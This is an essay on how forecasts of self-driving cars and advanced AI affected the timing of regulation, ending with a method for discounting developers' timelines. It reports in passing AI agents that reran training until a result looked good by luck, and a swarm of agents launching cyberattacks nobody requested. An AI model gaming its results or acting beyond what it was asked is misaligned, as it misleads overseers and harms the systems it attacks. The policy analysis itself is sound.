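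On the same day, the Department of Transportation released new guidance on automated driving that covered only Levels 3 to 5. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House had passed six days earlier, was also mainly about Levels 3 to 5. Tesla didn't recall Autopilot over its weak checks on drivers' attention until December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars. NHTSA's investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had played a part.

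The forecasts may have contributed to this delay. An official who expected cars to drive themselves by 2021 could reasonably have seen driver assistance as temporary and not worth years of rule-making. But no document shows anyone reasoning this way, and there are other explanations. NHTSA had few specialists in automation, and in January 2017 it had closed an earlier inquiry into Autopilot without finding a defect.

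Britain has also been late to restrict how companies market self-driving features. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons, companies there may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a car to the public unless the government has approved or listed it as able to drive itself. The rule will take effect more than nine years after ministers set their target for fully self-driving cars.

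### Whether permissive laws brought the cars sooner

Supporters of early legislation can reply that the laws helped self-driving cars to arrive at all, so they shouldn't be judged by whether the cars arrived on time. Companies won't spend billions of dollars on a product that the police or a court might stop. Britain's transport minister, Lilian Greenwood, argued that early permits would give businesses "the regulatory confidence to invest" (CiTTi Magazine, *UK to fast-track rollout of driverless passenger services under AV Act*). On this view, an optimistic forecast can help to bring about what it predicts by leading to a permissive law.

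Arizona is the best example in favour of light regulation. Its governor invited companies to test there in 2015, with few conditions, and Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix. But Uber also moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California stopped it from running them without a permit. One of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg 15 months later.

Comparing states suggests that the wording of a law matters less than its supporters claim. Nevada passed its law four years before Arizona's invitation but didn't get the first service. California was slower and stricter than either, yet most of Waymo's rides are now there. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that services have also spread across the country without a federal law. Waymo may have chosen cities mainly for their weather, roads and customers, so permissive laws may still have had some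 effect.

The reply is stronger in Europe because the legal default is different. Most American states allowed self-driving cars because nothing forbade them, so a new law mainly offered reassurance. In the European Union, as Duboz and colleagues explain, companies can introduce a new technology of this kind only once a regulation sets requirements for it. The EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but where they may carry passengers still depends on national traffic law, and Duboz and colleagues found that only Germany and France allowed them to.

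Permission alone hasn't been enough, since Germany and France had no driverless passenger service by October 2026 either. But a late law keeps a finished product off the road where new vehicles need approval first, while elsewhere it leaves people sharing the road with cars that nobody has checked.

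## Tracing the effect of forecasts on AI rules

Forecasts rarely explain when governments acted on AI, although they might seem more important there than for self-driving cars. Legislators who voted on self-driving cars could usually have seen one, while those who debated advanced AI were mostly considering dangers that nobody had yet seen. The clearest case of an official relying on a developer's predicted date led to a plan that Congress never passed.

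The table uses the same test of influence as for self-driving cars. "Unchanged" means there is no good evidence that a forecast affected the timing.

| Decision | Predicted date on record | Other explanations | Effect of forecasts on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' plan to license AI, September 2023 | Two to three years | ChatGPT's success | Documented, but the plan never became law |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | The same forecast | ChatGPT, a summit two days later | Plausibly hastened |
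| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | One to three years | The bill's design, lobbying | Unchanged |
| Trump's revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | None | A campaign promise | Unchanged |
| Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Two years | State powers, child safety | Unchanged |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | None | Companies' test results | Plausibly hastened |
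| EU delay to its high-risk duties, 2026 | None offered as a reason | Missing standards | Unchanged |
| Federal limits on new models, summer 2026 | None | What the models could already do | Unchanged |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six to 12 months | A serious incident, pressure from employees | Plausibly hastened |

### The Senate hearings and Biden's order

Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He proposed a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He didn't say when such AI would become dangerous. His closest statement to a forecast was that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, had a reason to hurry that didn't depend on when AI would become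 dangerous. He thought Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

On 25 July Amodei gave the same subcommittee his warning about biological attacks, which had a time frame of two to three years. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who was not selling an AI product, told the senators that human-level AI could be anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. Blumenthal focused on the nearest date, remarking that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that they might come sooner.

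In September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan for an independent body to license advanced AI. Congress never voted on it, so the companies had to decide for themselves what precautions to take. Two years was a reasonable period to plan around, given when Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, the leading model at the time, so Biden's officials were preparing for models that companies had yet to build. They set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and planned checks on the sale of made-to-order DNA.

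Officials who took Amodei's warning seriously might well have written such an order, but biosecurity experts had been asking for DNA checks for years, and the order mentions the "rapid speed" of AI's progress without giving a date. The choice of day is more simply explained by an international summit on AI safety, which opened in Britain two days later and which Vice-President Harris was going to attend.

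The order had a short rule lead time, with reporting beginning within 90 days, because Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. An order is also easy to cancel, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. The reporting duty therefore ended two weeks after Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

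### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

The bill contained no predicted date, but some of its supporters said how soon serious risks might arise. Anthropic, which thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that serious misuse might come "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks".

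Sceptics thought the danger was much further off. LeCun had argued that May that somebody should have a hint of a design for AI smarter than a house cat before anyone worked urgently on controlling AI much smarter than people. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical risks at the expense of existing ones such as deepfakes. Anyone who agreed with LeCun could wait for a better bill, but even a year's delay might be dangerous if Anthropic's dates were right.

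Newsom had Anthropic's estimate but vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he didn't argue that the danger was distant. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, but outsiders can't tell how much that influenced him.

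Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. In their final report, in June 2025, they found that evidence that AI could help novices make biological and other weapons had grown since their March draft, citing the companies' own test results. Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

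Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". That argument may have helped the bill pass, but the test results probably mattered more, because they were new since the veto of SB 1047. The veto delayed regulation by a year, since the first duties in SB 1047 would have started in January 2025. SB 53 is also weaker, because it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic had expected serious misuse to become possible in a period that began in August 2025, four months before SB 53 took effect.

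### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. A ten-year ban makes sense only if AI will do little harm in that time that existing laws can't deal with, or if Congress will write national rules before such harm occurs.

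Amodei attacked the ten-year ban in the New York Times on 5 June. He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wanted a national transparency standard instead. His argument would work even if the change took eight years, four times as long as he thought, because the ban would still have two years left.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill without noticing the ban, also came to oppose the ban, but she didn't rely on a forecast. Her reason was that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years".

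The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. A compromise between Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had collapsed the day before. Blackburn feared the ban would block laws that protected children and musicians, and many governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their powers. These objections are enough to explain the vote without Amodei's two-year forecast.

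The White House then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that further weakened state-level safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Lee (2025) reported in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* that David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, argued that America needed a single rulebook because state rules would "stymie innovation" and let China "race ahead".

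Developers' forecasts can support that argument as easily as they support Amodei's. A legislator who believes that powerful AI is two years away might want safety rules in place before it arrives, or might want to remove every obstacle so that an American company builds it first.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply weren't ready and that some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. It did not justify the delay by predicting that AI would develop more slowly than expected. Large European companies had also asked for a pause, complaining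 that the rules were unclear and complicated.

The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred the certainty of fixed dates. Under the version they agreed in 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. They did not postpone the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025.

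The Commission expected AI to advance quickly, which was a reason to hurry. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Officials had once expected this around 2050. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked what her statement was based on, and the Commission's evidence included statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

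So developers' forecasts had reached the head of the Commission, but the Commission still proposed the delay six months later. The delay doesn't necessarily contradict the forecasts. A biased recruitment program can harm people whether or not AI reasons like a human, and companies need the same standards in either case.

### From years to months in 2026

By June 2026, Amodei's main argument was about how long it takes to make rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two, whereas Congress can take several years to pass a law. He wanted to extend a Trump executive order on AI to require testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

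The government did restrict some new models that summer, but it based the restrictions on what the models could already do rather than on forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The government could act quickly because it didn't need a new law, much as California could suspend Cruise under existing regulations.

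On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

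The signatories wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown but weren't yet asking for one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, inferred that many of them expected automated research to accelerate soon. The signatories gave no date, and their request doesn't depend much on one, because preparing the tools would be worthwhile even with only a modest chance of needing them within a few years.

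The companies had a reason to involve the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down immediately. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents made cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The incident did little damage, but it prompted his warning about a swarm taking over the internet within six to 12 months.

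Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 researchers had much more to study, and he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the best time to slow down is after dangerous behaviour becomes visible but before it can do serious damage. A regulator who waits for that period needs an accurate forecast of how long it will last.

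The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 29 September, company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord included independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

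The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he has said that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies. His warning may therefore have hastened the accord, though the incident and the employees' letter had already put pressure on the White House. The accord is not binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

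### The proposed 60-to-90-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace development. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He also thought the government should be able to block training or releases.

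The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future".

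Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

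A law might well take effect only after Amodei's forecast period has ended. SB 53's first duties took effect about a year after the bill was introduced. At that pace, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2027 would bind companies in January 2028, but the six to 12 months Amodei gave in September 2026 end in September 2027. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after his first essay.

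Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If superintelligence is decades away, banning it now would disrupt very little. But the ban on precursors could be disruptive regardless of timing because, as the headline suggests, it might cover some current systems.

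In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he proposed using the pause to seek an international agreement.

Sacks, by contrast, had written in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that in those narratives one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were still close together. Evidence since then has weakened the part of his argument about self-improvement. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. But several companies are still competing at the frontier.

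| Who | What they want | What they assume about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a possible slowdown | Automated research may accelerate soon |
| Amodei | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days between a model's completion and its use in building the next | Severe danger could be six to 12 months away, and one or two extra years would help greatly |
| Lifland | A pause as soon as possible | Safety will take many years |
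| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and its precursors | The precursors are close enough to outlaw now |
| Sacks | No system of federal permits | No sudden leap is coming, while rules cost companies money immediately |

Amodei and Lifland both think the danger may be close. They disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe, so a more accurate forecast of AI's capabilities wouldn't settle their argument. Sacks and Amodei do disagree about capabilities, and better measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research could bring their views closer together.

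### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A forecast that a technology will arrive soon could help them get such regulation, since a legislature with little time to develop its own expertise may rely on the companies' drafts.

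In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder linked this to Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues.

By March 2026 Sacks's argument relied less on Anthropic's motives. According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but that making companies seek permission to release models would still favour large firms. He objected to Amodei's November proposals, saying that big companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

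Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a company with $10 million in revenue. Whether a particular law has this effect depends on whom it covers. A small startup would have been exempt from SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and is exempt from the most demanding duties in SB 53, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

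Exempting small companies has a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. A law that covered all of these models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

The record of who supported each law is also evidence against simple regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would be strange if the bill had served the leading companies. Altman's position on regulation has changed several times. He asked for a licensing agency in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and called in November 2026 for limits on how intelligent AI may become. OpenAI's forecasts mostly grew more ambitious over that period, so they don't explain why he turned against licensing.

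A plan OpenAI published in June 2026 provides stronger evidence for the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how federal rules would override state law in far more detail than how to measure models or set thresholds. If Congress adopted the part on overriding state law first, companies could be freed from their state obligations before the federal ones worked.

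Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, fits the charge less well. It would let Congress override state law only with rules at least as strict, according to The Decoder. Developers, including Anthropic, would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from choosing the most lenient one. Developers would face penalties for false statements, and the government could block their models.

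Still, a company can ask for limits on itself and gain from them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising make it harder to challenge the leading brand. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

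The 60-to-90-day wait is a harder case. It would hurt the company with the best model most, since that company has the most to gain from using it immediately, and rivals could catch up during the wait. That would weaken the leader against other large companies, but it wouldn't help a startup that can't afford to train a frontier model.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also distrusts Amodei's motives but wants more regulation. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He adds in a summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them.

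If the companies are trying to capture Congress, they have had little success so far. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a political liability and that Washington was losing patience with them. In the summer, Sacks had mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

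Suspicion of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to write the thresholds and tests themselves, and to ask small companies what these rules would cost them. It is a much weaker reason to do nothing, because without a federal law Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to wait at all.

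## Discounting a developer's timeline

A regulator who distrusts a developer's date still needs some date to plan around. Taking the developer's date as it stands assumes that developers are right on average, and ignoring it throws away what they know. The regulator can instead correct the date by a stated amount, in steps that somebody else can check:

1. Restate the claim as an event that a stranger could verify, and note how long a wait it promises.
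2. Choose a reference class of past forecasts that resemble this one.
3. Shift the date by the median wait multiple of that class.
4. Widen the single date into a range, using the scatter within the class.
5. Combine the result with forecasts from people outside the company.
6. Compare it with the rule lead time and decide whether to start.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good example because the date is public and a law on such systems could take years to write.

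### Restating the claim

According to TechRadar, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI could plausibly have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since described a system that works under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. A system that ran experiments very well but never proposed any would meet only OpenAI's description.

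Such differences can remain after the event. After OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a milestone calling for an "autonomous" system. OpenAI had already said what it had built, so much of the doubt was about the milestone's wording.

A regulator's test for 2028 could require that, by 31 March, an OpenAI system has taken ten research projects from a broad goal to a written result, choosing the questions itself. Each project would have taken a skilled researcher at least a month. People may approve each stage but may not correct the work, and outside experts must judge that at least half of the results are worth publishing. The system doesn't have to be on sale, since any danger from automated research begins when the company starts using the system.

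OpenAI's agents are still well short of this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

The promised wait runs from October 2025 to March 2028, which is 29 months.

### How the British Treasury corrects timetables

Reference class forecasting means predicting how a project will go from what happened to similar projects, rather than from its own plan. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain the idea with a school textbook he helped write in Israel in the 1970s. His team, which included an expert on school curricula, predicted that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert, who had made the same prediction, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished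 and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to correct such forecasts in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later developed it for transport planning. In 2004 he and the consultancy COWI calculated that British officials would have to add 40% to a railway project's budget to have an even chance of staying within it, and 57% to have an 80% chance. The right correction therefore depends partly on how much risk the planner will accept.

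HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, requires a similar correction across public spending. Under *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials must lengthen a proposal's timetable at the outset, using the average error in past forecasts for similar proposals. Organisations without such records can use the generic percentages in the Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of large public projects.

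| Type of project | Addition to building or development time | Addition to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment, software and leading-edge projects | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Officials have to start from the higher figure in each range, which is the average past overrun. They may reduce it only to the extent that they have dealt with the usual causes of delay, and someone independent should verify that they have.

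In an example from the Treasury, planners expect to build a specialist hospital in 28 months. Adding 39% for the usual overrun raises the estimate to 39 months. If the planners have chosen a contractor that has built such hospitals before, picked a proven design, studied the site and the likely demand, and written part of a good business case, these steps deal with about 24% of the usual overrun by the Treasury's weights. The addition then falls from 39% to 30%, and the estimate falls to 36 months.

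If officials treated OpenAI's automated researcher as a leading-edge project, they would add 54% to its 29-month timeline, a wait multiple of 1.54. That would make it 45 months and move the date from March 2028 to the summer of 2029. Even this correction may be too small, because OpenAI gave its timeline in October 2025, before anyone had shown that an automated researcher could be built. Mott MacDonald measured overruns from the outline business case, and the Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need a larger correction.

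Regulators could adopt the Treasury's burden of proof as well as its percentages, applying the full discount to a developer's date until independent evidence justified a smaller one. The on-time arrival of OpenAI's research intern would be a stronger reason for a smaller discount if an outside evaluator had confirmed it.

However, the Treasury is mostly worried about projects that finish late. To get an upper estimate of a road's cost, its officials rank comparable roads by cost and use the figure that only one in ten exceeded. A regulator preparing for a risky technology needs an early estimate instead, the date that comparable technologies would beat only one time in ten.

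### Which past forecasts resemble this one

Self-driving cars are the obvious reference class for a bold claim about AI, and the median wait for them was an estimated 2.2 times what companies had promised. The likely causes of that delay apply only partly to an AI system that does research. A car has to be safe almost every time, its maker needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove that it is, and a company must repeat some of the work in each city. A research system can be useful even if it wastes half its experiments, and a company can run it privately without a permit.

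Some problems appear only when a system works without supervision, and this can delay AI as it has delayed self-driving cars. In Epoch AI's experiment, agents repeated their training runs until one looked good by luck, a problem much like a new edge case discovered on the road.

Recent claims about AI are closer in subject, and the nine settled ones with a wait multiple have a median of about 0.9. But most of them promised something narrower than an automated researcher or looked only months ahead. The closest match is probably Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI mid-level engineer, which missed its date. Todd's rule for company leaders gives multiples of 1 to 3, a range that would include nearly any answer.

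Older predictions of human-level AI are no better guides. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had failed.

Regulators might also look to another industry that attracts investors by promising a breakthrough, such as cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. In early 2016 the American start-up Memphis Meats said it hoped to be selling its meat within five years. It served its first paying customers in July 2023, at a single restaurant in San Francisco, which gives a wait multiple of about 1.5. The multiple would be higher if the promise were taken to mean supermarket sales. Cultured meat needs factories, food-safety approval and far lower costs, so it would be a better comparison for household robots than for software that a company uses itself.

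All these classes consist mostly of optimists' forecasts, because people who think a technology is impossible or very distant rarely publish a date. That matters little when a regulator is correcting another founder's forecast, but the regulator would be wrong to apply the same discount to a cautious academic's forecast.

The best reference class is the one whose delays had causes that could also delay the new technology. No class fits an automated researcher well, so a regulator should choose two or three and report the result for each. The regulator should choose them before calculating the discount, because someone who chooses afterwards can get almost any answer.

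### The formula

Suppose a developer promises a wait of w months. The chance that the technology arrives within t months of the promise is:

**Chance of arrival within t = Φ((ln(t/w) − ln m) / s)**

Here m is the median wait multiple of the reference class, s is the spread of that class's multiples on a logarithmic scale, and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. In a spreadsheet, the formula is NORM.S.DIST((LN(t/w)-LN(m))/s, TRUE).

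The formula assumes that wait multiples are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative and forecast errors tend to be proportional to the wait. If the median multiple is 1, a promised capability is as likely to take more than twice the forecast wait as less than half.

With s at 0.5, about two-thirds of multiples fall between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. If the median multiple, m, is 1.5, the median arrival date for OpenAI's researcher would be mid-2029, with a one in ten chance that it arrives by September 2027 and a one in 20 chance that it arrives after January 2034.

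Now suppose Congress or a regulator starts on a rule in December 2026 and it binds companies three years later, in December 2029. That is 50 months after OpenAI announced its target, so t is 50 and w is 29. For m = 1.5:

- ln(50/29) = 0.545
- subtracting ln 1.5, which is 0.405, leaves 0.139
- dividing by 0.5 gives 0.28
- Φ(0.28) is about 61%.

| Median wait multiple (m) | Comparable record | Chance that the researcher arrives before the rule binds |
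|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roughly the recent claims about AI | 86% |
| 1.5 | Roughly the Treasury's figure for leading-edge projects | 61% |
| 3 | Somewhat worse than the carmakers' median | 13% |

These values of m and s are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for forecasts of automated research. But the table shows how much the conclusion depends on the reference class. Two regulators who agree about OpenAI, its technology and the speed of Congress could choose different reference classes, and one could conclude that the automated researcher will almost certainly come before the rule while the other thinks that very unlikely.

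Fourteen months of the wait have gone by without an automated researcher, which rules out the earliest dates. Allowing for this lowers the 86% to 85% and hardly changes the other two figures. The adjustment would matter more if the promised date were close or had passed.

A regulator unsure which of two classes applies should average the chances they give, not their multiples. Giving equal weight to multiples of 1 and 3 produces a chance of 50%. Using their average, 2, produces 38% because it leaves out the possibility that OpenAI's timeline is right.

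### Adding independent forecasts

The discount corrects for developers' past errors but adds no new evidence about the technology. Outside forecasters can supply some. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

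The group's simplest model extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. One author estimated that in mid-2026 AI was making them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. The author expected that gain to double every five months, and thought that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028. Models based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's time horizons gave similar dates.

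The group's full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Another author thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems. The rule in the example would bind only a month before January 2030, so a regulator can average the 60% with the discounted forecast. The average is 73% for a multiple of 1, about 61% for 1.5 and 37% for 3, so adding one outside forecast roughly halves the gap between the reference classes.

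The two forecasts are about different events, however. An Automated Coder only has to write software, and a company might have one for some time before it had a system that could choose good research questions. If the regulator cut the outside forecast to 40% for this reason, the average for a multiple of 3 would be 27%. The outside forecast is also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

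It is also not fully independent, because one of its inputs is Anthropic's survey of its own staff. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. That is more aggressive than OpenAI's target, which allows supervision, but his estimate needs discounting too because he co-founded Anthropic.

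A good record over one year is little reason to give more weight to an outsider's longer forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. Both groups did about equally well at predicting the next year's test scores. They may disagree instead about what high scores mean, which benchmark results can't settle.

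### When to start the rule

Being early and being late both cost something. If each cost grows steadily with time, a regulator should:

**Start now if chance of arrival before the rule binds > early cost ÷ (early cost + late cost)**

Putting off the work by a month adds a month without protection if the technology arrives before the rule would have taken effect. Otherwise, it avoids a month of premature regulation. Delay is worthwhile only when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm, and the two are equal at the threshold in the formula.

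If a premature rule would cost $50 million a year and a missing one would cost $200 million, the threshold is 50 ÷ (50 + 200), or 20%.

| Cost of lateness relative to earliness | Threshold | m = 1 (86%) | m = 1.5 (61%) | m = 3 (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Start | Start | Wait |
| Four times | 20% | Start | Start | Wait |
| Ten times | 9% | Start | Start | Start |

If one cost is four times the other, a regulator who applied even the harsh multiple of 3 would wait only seven months while the others started. Under that multiple, the chance of arrival reaches 20% about 57 months after OpenAI's announcement, so the regulator should aim for a rule that binds in July 2030 and begin work in July 2027. If the two costs were equal, the same multiple would delay the start by about three years.

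If the harm were ten times as large, the decision would be the same whichever discount was applied to the developer's timeline. A legislature that considers an uncontrolled automated researcher a serious danger could therefore start drafting legislation without settling the argument about OpenAI's forecasting record.

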